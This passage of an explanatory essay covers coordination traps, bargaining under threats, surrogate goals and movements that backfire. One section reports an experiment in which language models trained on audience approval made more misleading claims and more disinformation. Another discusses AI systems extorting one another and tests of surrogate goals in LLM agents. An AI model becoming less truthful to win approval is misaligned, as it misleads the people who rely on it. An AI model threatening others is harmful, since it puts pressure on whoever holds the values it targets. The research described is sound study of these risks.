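There are two reasons to be cautious about the dollar amounts. First, the mass departure was unlikely to happen. It would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and the panel they recruited from included, on average, 7% of students at the colleges concerned. Instagram participants still put the chance at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely would have paid more. Second, only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Among Instagram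 users who refused, 39% preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

Only 33% of the TikTok users in the experiment said they would prefer a world in which TikTok had never existed, far fewer than the 60% who would have paid for everyone to take a month off it. The trap looks real for many students, but the evidence that most TikTok users are in it depends on which of these two questions one asks.

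Luxury goods may work in a similar way, as a contest over rank in which each purchase makes other people's possessions look shabbier. In the 2023 draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 44% of people who had bought themselves brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would rather live in a world without those brands, as did 69% of people who owned none. No money was at stake in the survey, and some owners may have answered that way to sound modest.

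In a market like this, a company can also gain by making life worse for people who don't buy its product. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that Apple may do this by having iPhones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which mark the sender as someone without an iPhone. Such a feature can raise demand without making the phone better.

### Language models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competition for approval would make language models less truthful. They asked two small downloadable models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stick to the facts.

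For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model played 20 members of the public with different life stories, who gave their thoughts on the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts on each message.

The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained selves. A further language model checked the messages for misleading or harmful content. The next table gives the percentage of messages that it flagged, with a range where the two versions of the training gave different results:

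| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales | 0.9 | 1.3–1.4 | 2.3 | 2.4–2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.0–7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 | 29.9–30.0 | 23.0 | 24.5–25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.0–4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5–6.6 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.7–1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2–1.4 |

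The models' behaviour got worse in nine of the ten comparisons. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In another, it changed the stated death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell.

The summary of *Moloch's Bargain* reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. This figure is Qwen's rise from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, a large relative change in something that remained uncommon. Some of the other changes rest on very few messages. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products, so Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to about 15 at most. Qwen also won almost no extra sales, so in that case it became less truthful for little gain.

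El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Populism and misleading sales claims rose again, but election disinformation was unchanged on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. So the first two effects look fairly robust, while the other two seem to depend on the audience.

Real people also judged some of the sales pitches, and they preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This shows the model had learned something about persuading humans, but not whether those people would have been happy with what they bought. Nobody measured whether the audience ended up worse off.

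The experiment also didn't include rivals who responded to each other. Each model learned from an audience's choice between two of its own messages, much as it would from any other approval score. The trap appears only when we add a second seller. A seller who uses the trained Llama wins about 56% of simulated customers against one who uses the original. If both use the trained version, each presumably goes back to 50%, and customers hear slightly more misleading claims than before. This is the same pattern as in the table for the two towns, but it is inferred from El and Zou's results rather than observed.

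### Ways out

People often get out of traps like these, and the two towns have several ways to do it. They could sign a contract under which a town that campaigns pays the other the equivalent of 15 points. Each town would then do better by holding back, whatever the other did. If the other town held back, campaigning would bring 55 instead of 70, which is less than the 60 from holding back. If the other town campaigned, holding back would bring 55 with the compensation, while joining in would bring 50.

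The towns may not need a contract, because they will still be neighbours next year. Each could refrain from campaigning as long as the other does, and campaign every year after a breach. A town that broke this understanding would then gain 10 points this year and lose 10 points in every later year. Keeping to it is better for a town that values next year's education more than half as much as this year's and discounts each later year at the same rate.

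Repeated dealing works much less well for 4,000 drivers, who don't know each other and can't tell who used the link. The council could close the link, which would return everyone to 65 minutes, or charge a toll for the harm that using it does to other drivers. If drivers disliked the toll as much as 22.5 minutes of driving, 500 of them would use the link and the average journey would take 64.7 minutes, the lowest average possible.

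But the toll alone would not leave drivers better off than before the link opened. Those who used the link would drive for 45 minutes and pay a toll worth another 22.5 minutes to them, while the others would spend 67.5 minutes on the old routes. Either way, they would lose the equivalent of 67.5 minutes, up from 65 before the link opened. Drivers would be better off only if the council gave the money back or spent it on something they value. If it shared the money equally, each driver would get back the equivalent of about 2.8 minutes, which would bring the total down to 64.7.

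Being a little less selfish can get people out of some of these traps, but not all of them. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander's essay, argues that he seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that niceness can win if we lower this to 95%. But when everyone uses the link, a driver who leaves it adds 5 minutes to her own journey and saves the others about 40 minutes in total. If she gives other people's time a twentieth of the weight of her own, those 40 minutes count as only 2, and she stays on the link. She would leave only if she gave their time more than an eighth of the weight of her own. A twentieth is enough only where the harm to others is more than twenty times the gain to oneself. Still, even mildly unselfish people may be more willing to vote for a toll than to give up the link alone.

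Shared rules also have to cover everyone who competes. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They met no comparable restriction on sales or social media. This rule binds every campaign that uses OpenAI's service, but a campaign can instead use a model that anyone can download, as El and Zou did in their main experiments. The problem is worse between countries, which have no government above them to enforce an agreement on weapons.

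Bursztyn and colleagues think their results give some support to taxes and limits on social media use, but most of all to restrictions on design features that make people afraid of being left out. Under such restrictions, people could still use apps they enjoy and would find it less painful to leave the ones they don't.

All these remedies have drawbacks, and Richard Ngo has criticised the Moloch picture for ignoring them. He thinks Alexander compares the coordination failures we have with an imaginary world of perfect coordination. Ngo was replying to a critic who had raised much the same objection to Ngo's own idea of pessimisation, and he conceded that people should not use either concept as a direct guide to action.

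The objection has force against the example of the two towns. They lose 10 points by campaigning only if they can make an agreement without giving up any points. If lawyers and inspectors reduce each town's score by 4 points, the most each can reach is 56, and the loss is 6. If an agreement reduces each score by 12, the towns do better to go on campaigning, and the supposed failure is the best they can manage. Braess's drivers are different because they didn't need to coordinate to get a 65-minute journey. They had it every morning until the council opened the link, even though they chose their routes as selfishly as they do now.

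## When is a value harmed on purpose?

Eastham and Westham made each other's schools worse without wanting to. Eastham campaigned to get teachers and would have been just as happy to get them from somewhere else. Suppose instead that Eastham wants money and threatens to wreck Westham's school buses unless Westham pays. Eastham chooses this threat because the damage would be bad for Westham. Ngo uses the term "direct pessimisation" for cases like this, in which one party chooses an action because it is bad by another's values. The motive may be revenge, deterrence, cruelty or extortion. He distinguishes these cases from those in which people help bring about the opposite of their own aims.

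### Means and side effects

A court may imprison a burglar only to stop him burgling more houses. His unhappiness is a side effect, and the court would keep him there even if he came to like it. If the court wants to deter other burglars, it needs him to be unhappy, because a punishment that people enjoy wouldn't deter them. If it wants retribution, his unhappiness is the goal itself. Ngo counts deterrence and retribution as direct pessimisation, but not imprisonment that only prevents more burglaries.

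Finkelstein (2022), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, similarly distinguishes harming an attacker to make his attack impossible from threatening harm to dissuade him. The two can differ morally. In her example, a military commander may threaten disproportionate retaliation even though carrying it out would ordinarily be wrong.

One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would happen if the victim's values changed. Suppose Westham stopped caring about its buses and started caring about its park. Thieves who wanted scrap metal would still take the buses, but someone who wanted to pressure Westham would target the park.

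Deliberate harm is hard to separate from incidental harm in war, where bombing a factory stops production and also terrifies the workers, and a commander may welcome both. The distinction is also unclear in contests over rank. If Eastham spreads rumours about Westham's schools to overtake them, the harm is a means, but the tactic would work even if Westham didn't mind. Ngo admits he can't find a principled distinction between sadism, revenge, deterrence and hurting people for advantage. The motive still matters in practice, because an extortionist will usually stop if he gets his money and a sadist may not.

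An extortionist wants to do as much harm as possible relative to what he gives up to do it. He therefore has little reason to push a value to the lowest level he can reach, unlike an enemy who wants to do as much damage as possible.

### How a threat changes a deal

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, John Nash (1953) extended his theory of bargaining to situations that involve threats. In his model, each party first chooses a threat that it must carry out if the talks fail, and then the parties bargain. The disagreement point is what each party gets if both carry out their threats.

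Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If the parties can divide the total however they like, the solution gives each of them the same gain. Nash (1950) explains that one can derive a solution either from properties it ought to have or from a model of the negotiation.

Suppose the towns can create value worth 100 by building a college together. If the talks fail and neither town does anything hostile, both stay where they are, so the disagreement point is 0 for each and they split the 100 equally. Now suppose Eastham can wreck Westham's buses, which would cost Westham 40 and Eastham 10. The disagreement point becomes −10 for Eastham and −40 for Westham. A deal is now worth 150 more than disagreement, so each town gains 75 over its own disagreement level. Eastham ends up with 65 and Westham with 35. In general,

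Eastham's share = (total + Eastham's disagreement level − Westham's disagreement level) / 2

If carrying out a threat would hurt the other town more than the threatener, the threat therefore raises the threatener's share by half the difference. Here the difference is 40 − 10 = 30, so the share rises by 15. A threat that would hurt both towns equally doesn't raise the threatener's share.

Westham may have a threat of its own. If it can do 15 of damage to Eastham at a cost of 5 to itself, it recovers some of what it lost:

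| Who can threaten | Disagreement point (Eastham, Westham) | Deal (Eastham, Westham) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Eastham | −10, −40 | 65, 35 |
| Both | −25, −45 | 60, 40 |

In all these cases, nobody touches a bus and the deal is worth 100 in total. Westham also ends up better off than before the talks, though worse off than if Eastham had been unable to threaten it. But if there were no college to build, the total would be zero, and the formula would give Eastham 15 and Westham −15. Westham would give up 15 to be left alone and end up worse off than before the talks, even though Eastham never carried out its threat.

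The towns have also made failure more harmful. A breakdown without threats would leave both where they started, but when both have made threats, they lose a combined 70 and still don't build the college.

### Why anyone carries out a threat

If Westham refuses to pay, wrecking the buses costs Eastham 10 and brings in no money. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Daniel Ellsberg (1968) observes that threats are implausible because carrying them out usually harms the threatener or is irrational. The threatener therefore has to make the threat plausible enough to work.

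How plausible that is depends on the demand and the harm. Suppose Eastham demands 15. Westham loses 15 if it pays, and 40 if it refuses and Eastham carries out the threat. Paying is therefore better for Westham if it thinks the threat is more than 37.5% (15/40) likely to be carried out. If Eastham is certain to carry it out but Westham puts the chance at 30%, Westham refuses and loses its buses. Both towns are then worse off than before, even though Westham chose sensibly given what it believed.

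Such misjudgements are hard to avoid. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, writes that the hardest part of deterrence is communicating intentions. Nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes make sincere threats and then change their minds, so a country facing a threat can't learn much from the words alone.

Giving up the option to back down can make a threat more believable. *Credible Commitments* gives the example of American troops in Cold War Europe. A Soviet invasion would have had to destroy them, and the United States was very unlikely to accept tens of thousands of deaths, so it would have been compelled to fight.

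Commitments like this are dangerous when both sides make them too early. Suppose Eastham hires a crew to wreck the buses unless 15 arrives by Friday, and can't cancel the order. On the same day, Westham bans payment with a law it can't repeal. Each commitment would have worked if the other town had learned of it in time to give way. With both in place, the crew is certain to wreck the buses.

A threatener may also carry out a failed threat so that people believe the next one. If wrecking Westham's buses costs Eastham 10 but persuades one other town to pay 15 it would otherwise have refused to pay, Eastham gains overall. Nash's model assumes that the parties are bound to carry out their threats. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcement is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly.

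People can take revenge without expecting any future benefit, and revenge tends to provoke more revenge. Ngo's examples include sanctions and blockades that escalate into fighting.

### Threats over the long-term future

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that aims to reduce suffering, has published work on threats between powerful AI systems. On its blog, Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* considers an AI system that controls important resources and has learned what people care about. Another AI system that wanted those resources might threaten to do whatever would most effectively violate those preferences, such as killing people. Learning human values accurately makes the first system more useful to its owners, but it also shows an extortionist what to threaten.

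William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss a larger version of the problem in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will bring about a very good future. They see great promise in trade between people with different moral views. For example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about preventing litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. Trades on a cosmic scale could give several groups almost everything they want, and superintelligent AI might help by making contracts that nobody can break.

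Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals being mistreated and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Unbreakable contracts might make this worse, since Alice could use one to commit herself to carrying out the threat.

Caring strongly about avoiding something makes a person easier to threaten. If wrecked buses would cost Westham 400 instead of 40, paying 15 would be better whenever the chance of an attack was above 3.75%. People who think suffering matters far more than happiness are also easier to threaten. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may also be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

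A note in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, shows how even a few executed threats could matter a lot. Suppose executed threats use 1% of all resources and the other 99% produce good things. If a unit of resources can do as much harm as good, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98% of the maximum. If it can do 100 times as much harm as good, the future is worth 99 − 100 = −1%, which is worse than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect threats to aim more at causing harm than at withholding or destroying good things, because harm generally gives more leverage for the same resources.

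Some moral views are vulnerable even without such a large weight. Suppose good things can add at most 1 to the value of the future, bad things can subtract at most 1, and the two are counted separately. A vast future in which some threats are carried out would probably reach both limits, so its value would be about zero. If there were no limit on how much bad things could subtract, the total would probably be negative.

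These conclusions depend on Forethought's assumption that executed threats will use a small but meaningful share of future resources. Forethought doesn't estimate how likely this is. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats in depth, and that there is little public writing about them, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

### Refusing to give in

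If Eastham is certain that Westham will never pay, threatening the buses can't bring in any money. Schelling compares this with threatening a puppy, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*. If the puppy can't hear, understand or control itself, the threat can't work, and the owner probably won't bother to make it.

The policy fails badly when the threatener doesn't know about it, doesn't believe it or has already committed itself, because Westham then suffers the full harm. Baumann also objects that refusal makes threateners worse off, which gives them a reason to punish anyone who adopts the policy. That punishment would harm what the victim really cares about.

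It is also unclear which demands to refuse. Suppose Westham says it will build the college only if it gets 60 of the 100. Eastham could call this a threat, but if it rejects every hard bargain, it will lose many deals worth having. Baumann thinks distinguishing threats from mutually beneficial trade is quite difficult, and a policy of refusing threats depends on getting that distinction right.

### Giving the threatener something else to aim at

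A threatener targets whatever the victim cares about, so a victim might protect itself by caring about something harmless, called a surrogate goal. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it. In Baumann's example, Alice fears death threats, so she makes herself care just as strongly about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Bob can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If negotiations fail and he carries out the threat, he makes a useless sphere and Alice survives.

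Westham could instruct its negotiator to treat Eastham burning 10 of its own money as being as bad as losing the buses. Both threats cost Eastham the same and put the same pressure on the negotiator, so the deal is still 65 to 35. But if the talks fail and Eastham burns the money, Westham's true loss from the threat is zero instead of 40. This surrogate goal protects Westham from the harm but not from extortion. Eastham is no worse off, so it has no reason to punish Westham for adopting the goal.

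The proposal has several difficulties:

- Eastham has to believe that the negotiator really cares about burned money. Once the negotiator does care, it has a reason to hide the fact. Baumann suggests that AI systems could have surrogate goals from the start, or could let others inspect or simulate them.
- If burning money is less attractive to Eastham than wrecking buses, Eastham will go back to the buses. If it is more attractive, Westham will receive more threats. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, a follow-up by Baumann, points out that the threatener may have private information about its own costs, which makes it hard to find the right balance.
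- Bob may threaten Alice's life and the sphere together to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests making larger spheres worse, so that Bob can raise the stakes without adding the death threat.
- Alice's relatives also want her to live. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, a death threat still puts pressure on the whole family at once, and Bob may prefer it.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers sampled each model's answer to a scenario 20 times and compared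 how often it gave in to each version.

Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than two other methods. One trained the model on examples of the right response. The other used three separate steps, in which a model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and then answered the translation without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. These two methods matched the ordinary responses about equally well, but the three-step method had fewer side effects. The researchers checked for side effects partly with 1,216 situations in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, because the surrogate goal shouldn't make a model oppose, for example, artists who burn banknotes.

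The experiment used older models whose ordinary responses to threats were odd. In early trials, some seemed never to give in, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions to correct both tendencies. The experiment also tested only the victim's behaviour. Its scenarios fixed the threats in advance, so it can't show whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and target it instead.

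### Banning threats

Most countries already outlaw extortion, and many courts won't enforce a contract signed under duress. A similar rule for powerful AI systems, or for groups dividing up the future, would deal with both the harm and the loss of resources. But Forethought points out that existing laws don't exclude every threat that could destroy value. Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. A ban would have to distinguish that request from a threat to create suffering that Alice can't bear, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect an objective line is very difficult to draw.

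It may also be hard to get everyone to agree to a ban and keep to it. Eastham expects 65 with its threat and 50 without it, so it would want 15 to give the threat up. Westham would then be giving Eastham as much as the threat was worth, though the buses would no longer be at risk. A ban also needs an enforcer whose own power to punish is enough to deter the strongest party.

### How many threats would anyone carry out?

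There are good reasons to expect that few threats will be carried out. A threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, and one that clearly can't work isn't worth making. Even when a victim refuses, the threatener often does better to back down. Carrying out a threat may also provoke retaliation. Ngo notes, for example, that regimes that use torture provoke opposition at home and abroad. Powerful AI systems might also be able to verify each other's commitments, which would prevent many of the misjudgements that lead to disaster between people. For example, Westham would pay if it could see that Eastham had no way to cancel its wrecking crew's orders.

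Better information might not be enough, though. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* shows that bargaining can have wasteful outcomes even when both sides have perfect information and would be much better off agreeing. The parties would also need to verify each other's commitments before making their own, but each has a reason to commit first.

Executed threats would be rare, but how reassuring that is depends on how much weight one gives to the harm. If they used 0.1% of all resources and harm counted 100 times as much as good, the future would keep about 90% of its value. If harm counted 1,000 times as much, the same 0.1% would make the future slightly worse than nothing.

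## Why do some movements and organisations bring about the opposite of their aim?

Both opponents and supporters can harm a cause. Ngo's 2025 survey divides pessimisation into three types. Direct pessimisation is deliberate harm by an opponent, such as carrying out a threat. In indirect pessimisation, people who care about a goal make it much easier for others to bring about the opposite. In perverse pessimisation, the group that claims to champion the goal works against it.

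### Tools, arguments and attention

People who want to protect something have to learn what affects it, and they usually tell others. Ngo's simplest example of indirect pessimisation is telling the wrong people. Some scientists fear the creation of mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. A campaign against it may give somebody the idea of making it.

Suppose a group warns 10,000 people about a dangerous technology. One in a hundred tries to prevent it, and each of them lowers the risk by 1 unit. One in a thousand decides to build it, and each of them raises the risk by 20 units. In total, the warning lowers the risk by 100 units and raises it by 200, even though ten times as many people try to prevent the technology as build it. If a better plan let each person working on prevention lower the risk by 3 units, the warning would do more good than harm. Ngo therefore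 thinks indirect pessimisation happens most easily when advocates don't have very good proposals for what people should do.

Campaigns can also create opponents among the people they convince. Ngo's example is the claim that higher education makes people more progressive. Anyone who believes it and wants people to be less progressive has a reason to limit higher education. If a campaign for higher education convinces 1,000 undecided people of this claim, and only 400 of them welcome more progressives, it gains 400 supporters and 600 opponents.

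He sees a similar danger in tying causes together. A campaign for school music might declare itself part of a wider struggle for higher taxes. This may win over people who want higher taxes, but it also gives music lovers who oppose tax rises a reason to stay away.

Physical tools can also increase the risk they are meant to reduce. People sometimes propose building technology to push dangerous asteroids away from Earth, but the same technology could push an asteroid towards Earth. As a made-up example, suppose the natural chance of a disastrous strike is 1 in a million per year, and the technology would prevent nine strikes out of ten. If the chance of somebody misusing it to cause a strike is 2 in a million per year, the total risk rises from 1 to 2.1 in a million. Ngo thinks misuse would be the most likely cause of a strike, because dangerous asteroids so rarely hit Earth naturally.

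He also counts OpenAI's accident with the reversed reward as an example, because the training could find what people disliked only by using a measure of what they liked. He suspects that tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems will help companies develop those abilities faster, though he gives no evidence.

Although bad side effects are common, Ngo thinks those that produce the opposite of a goal need their own name, because the same few mechanisms threaten many different goals and fear makes them hard to think about. The more people fear failing, the more strongly they feel that something must be done, and the less they want to imagine how acting might make things worse.

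### Champions who need the problem

A charity that cures a disease puts itself out of work. Ngo argues that a group's members, especially the powerful and long-serving ones, may therefore come to fear success. A solution from outside can be particularly unwelcome, because accepting it means admitting that the group's own strategy wasn't working. He describes the same problem in online communities of men who want partners but can't find them, where anyone who found one would lose the community.

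A movement can also come to be dominated by people who depend on the problem, even if nobody changes their mind. On Econlib, Kevin Corcoran borrows an argument from the economist Anthony de Jasay, who thought that institutions devoted to their own survival tend to drive out those devoted to the public good. Suppose two charities, each with 100 staff, fight a disease whose cases halve every ten years. One cuts its staff in proportion to the cases, while the other insists that things are as bad as ever and keeps everyone. After twenty years the first has 25 people and the second still has 100, so 80% of those working on the disease belong to the charity that denies any progress.

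This explains how a movement might exaggerate a problem, which wastes money and misleads people, but not why it would make the problem worse. Corcoran cites research in which people who identified strongly as activists reported higher well-being. He infers that some take part mainly for the satisfaction it brings, but people can enjoy a struggle without wanting it to last.

His main example of an organisation outliving its purpose is the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio. When polio had almost disappeared in the United States, the charity turned to birth defects. This supports the claim that organisations try to stay in existence, but it also shows that they can do so harmlessly, since a charity that can move to another problem has no reason to prolong the old one. A commenter on the post saw nothing sinister in the change, because the charity knew how to raise money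 and plenty of problems remained. The commenter added that charities compete for donors, who would eventually lose interest in a problem that had gone away.

Ngo's second mechanism concerns power inside a group. A member who openly defies what the group stands for, and gets away with it, shows that nobody dares to object. Ngo calls this "vice signalling" and expects to find it among politicians and in high-pressure law and finance firms. When enough members know about such behaviour, they may conclude that everyone powerful sides with the offenders. Ambitious members then start to punish anyone who tries to uphold the group's stated values. Doing the job well in such a group makes a person a target, so this mechanism also adds to the fear of success.

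His evidence for this is thin. One example is Gerald Ratner, the head of a jewellery company, who called his own products "total crap", apparently to show how cynical he was. He also says that the American military tends to persecute people who expose crimes in its ranks, although obedience to the law is one of its strongest official values. Both cases have simpler explanations. Ratner may have been trying to be funny, and officers may punish whistleblowers because they fear embarrassment or prosecution.

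Ngo also thinks perverse pessimisation tends to limit itself, because an organisation that works against its own purpose gets weaker and healthier rivals can replace it. Start-ups can beat big companies partly for this reason. Replacement is less comforting as a remedy for governments, because millions of people may suffer while a government fails.

### Would it have happened anyway?

A movement can be associated with a bad outcome without having caused it. As with the town's testing programme, a fair assessment compares the outcome with what would have happened without the effort. Ngo seldom makes this comparison, though most of his examples need it.

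The claim about asteroids is a prediction that depends on guesses about misuse, because nobody has ever steered an asteroid into Earth. The baseline also matters, because ordinary progress in spaceflight might eventually give people the ability to steer asteroids anyway. If it would have done so thirty years later, a deflection programme adds only thirty years of possible misuse and extra protection.

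Ngo's main example of a movement rejecting outside solutions is the environmentalists who oppose nuclear power, and often solar and wind projects too. To establish that this was perverse pessimisation, one would have to show both that their opposition left the environment worse off, after counting everything else the movement had achieved, and that they opposed nuclear power because they were afraid of losing their cause. If they were afraid of radiation instead, they made a mistake, or perhaps weighed the risks differently.

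Even the first step, that environmentalism held back nuclear power, is uncertain. *Pessimization is just ordinary failure* questions whether environmentalism deserves all the blame, because Britain also struggles to build reservoirs and housing, including in cases where environmentalists play no part. Fire rules and window requirements also get in the way. If a country can hardly build anything, it might have built few reactors even without an environmental movement. A good test would compare similar countries with strong and weak environmental movements, but neither Ngo nor his critic attempts one.

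The third example concerns people who warned early on that advanced AI could be dangerous. Ngo says they did a lot to raise awareness but had few practical strategies to offer, so much of the attention went into founding companies that now race to build it. Neither he nor his critic disputes that some of these companies have roots in the AI safety community, but they disagree about what that implies. Without the warnings, other people, perhaps less careful ones, might have founded similar companies a little later. Ngo doesn't estimate how much sooner the warnings led to these companies or how much caution they added, and both estimates are needed to conclude that the warnings made things worse.

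The reversed-reward accident has the best evidence of his examples, because the researchers could compare the result with the original model. But it was a programming error in one laboratory, so it can't show how movements behave.

### The case for ordinary failure

*Pessimization is just ordinary failure* argues that familiar causes explain these cases well enough. Sometimes activists lose. They get involved in an area because it is going badly, and when it continues to go badly, an outsider may associate them with the outcome. Sometimes they are wrong about one important thing, and that mistake cancels a lot of good work. Any popular cause also attracts opportunists. People with no previous interest in the environment cite it to oppose building next to their homes, and businessmen can use talk of AI safety to raise money.

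The reply adds that some apparent sabotage comes from needing allies. Imagine a group trying to stop an oil company from building a refinery on wetlands. It wins by bringing together people who worry about the climate, people who love the countryside, neighbours who dislike noise and people who hate all big companies. The next year, a green-energy firm wants to cover some farmland with solar panels, and the countryside lovers object. If the group sides with them, it will be an environmental group opposing clean energy. If it doesn't, it may lose them before its next fight, against farmers who want to plough up a moor. Either choice can look foolish later, even if nobody in the group fears success.

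The critic's main complaint is that Ngo compares real movements with imaginary ones that never make mistakes, when the realistic alternative is whatever would replace them. The critic thinks the Bolsheviks were probably worse than the average revolution that might have replaced them, and is unsure about environmentalists. The critic thinks the AI safety community did well, because its likely replacement was optimists who would hardly have noticed the risks. These verdicts are no better supported than Ngo's. The critic is also answering a different question, because a movement can do harm compared with having no movement and still do less harm than its likeliest replacement.

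The critic fears that the word "pessimised" will make people think less, because once somebody has applied it to a project, there seems to be no need to find out what went wrong. It might also discourage people from trying anything difficult, since those who do nothing can always say that they didn't make things worse.

Ngo agreed with much of this. He accepted that the concept could demoralise people, and that a goal of not doing something, such as not pessimising, is a poor guide to what to do instead. He would rather people aimed at virtues such as courage and integrity, which he thinks protect groups against all these failures. The critic then said that activists work among opponents, where a small mistake does more harm than it would elsewhere, and suggested judging the concept by whether one remedy helps with most of the resulting failures. If it does, they have something in common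 and deserve a common name.

By that standard, perverse pessimisation looks more promising than indirect pessimisation. Courage and integrity might well help in a group whose members punish honesty. They would help much less with asteroid deflection, where well-meaning engineers could build a tool that somebody else misuses decades later. Secrecy or tight control seems a likelier remedy there.

Ngo also said he wanted to describe the mechanisms more formally and precisely, and that failing to do so should count significantly against the concept. This is a fair standard. Neth's Actual Balance, for example, specifies when a proxy that leaves something out will make things worse, so we can check whether a given case meets it. An equally useful account of indirect pessimisation would have to specify when a tool or argument helps opponents more than supporters. The sums above about warnings and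 asteroids don't do this, because they take the amount of misuse as given.

Commenting on the reply, another reader distinguished errors that merely add noise from errors that point away from the goal, a distinction such a theory would need. The reader thought that errors pointing away from the goal rarely outweigh the pressure towards it, and concluded that movements that backfired had usually been unlucky with one or two big mistakes. Fear of success would be an error that points away from the goal. Being wrong about reactors could be either kind, depending on why people were wrong.

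### An old argument against reform

Ngo warns that people could accuse anyone doing something valuable of pessimisation. Opponents of reform have long made a similar accusation. Hirschman (1988) called it the perversity thesis, the claim that a reform will achieve the exact opposite of its aim. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, he traced it from the French Revolution to modern attacks on the welfare state. He distinguished it from the claim that a reform will merely fall short or have unwelcome side effects, and from the futility thesis, that a reform will change nothing important.

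Hirschman thought the argument that a policy will backfire is popular because opponents gain little by attacking a goal that most of the public approves of, such as helping the poor. They can instead endorse the goal, sincerely or not, and argue that the policy will produce more poverty. The argument is simple, surprising and, if true, devastating. He added that progressives use it too when their opponents are in power.

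The perversity thesis, which holds that attempts to improve society bring about the opposite of their aim, is sometimes true. In 1790 Edmund Burke predicted that the French Revolution would end in the rule of an "ignoble oligarchy", and within a few years a small committee was governing France by terror. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, points out that Hirschman never claimed the thesis was always wrong. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), Hirschman claimed that real perverse effects are much rarer than people say.

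Hirschman later wrote in The American Prospect that reformers should look for perverse effects themselves, but not endlessly. He described an American proposal to take child support directly from the wages of absent fathers. Somebody circulated a long list of ways it might go wrong. Fathers might take jobs that paid in cash, move to another state under a new name, or press women to have abortions. Hirschman objected that we learn very little about how common such reactions will be by imagining them.

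Even a real reaction of this kind may only reduce the benefit. Suppose 400 of 1,000 absent fathers were paying before the change. The new rule collects money from another 400, but 50 of the original payers switch to cash jobs and stop paying. The number who pay still rises from 400 to 750. An opponent could truthfully say that the rule made 50 fathers stop paying, but the rule would still have achieved its aim.

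Sunstein discusses a case where the net effect may be the reverse. Many American employers automatically enrol their staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. The legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argue that this has often reduced total saving, because the plans set a low default contribution of about 3% of pay and people tend to leave it there. Suppose that 100 workers earn the same pay, and that without automatic enrolment 60 of them would have joined and saved 6%. The average across all 100 would be 3.6%. If automatic enrolment raises membership to 90 but everyone enrolled saves 3%, the average drops to 2.7%. If half of the original 60 still choose 6%, the average stays at 3.6%. The result therefore depends on how many people keep the default rate, which employers can check in their records.

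Automatic enrolment is an example of a nudge, a measure that steers people but leaves them free to choose. Sunstein also describes a criticism of nudges that closely resembles indirect pessimisation. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who have worked on nudges, argue that small changes aimed at individuals draw support away from taxes and regulation that would work better. They note that companies keep backing the individual approach, and think this is because the companies expect it to fail. If Chater and Loewenstein are right, researchers who wanted to solve social problems have helped opponents of reform. Sunstein sees the argument as a modern case of the rhetoric Hirschman described. He thinks a few nudges make the problem worse but many don't, and he would rather people tested each one than debated nudges in general.

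### Frightening teenagers away from crime

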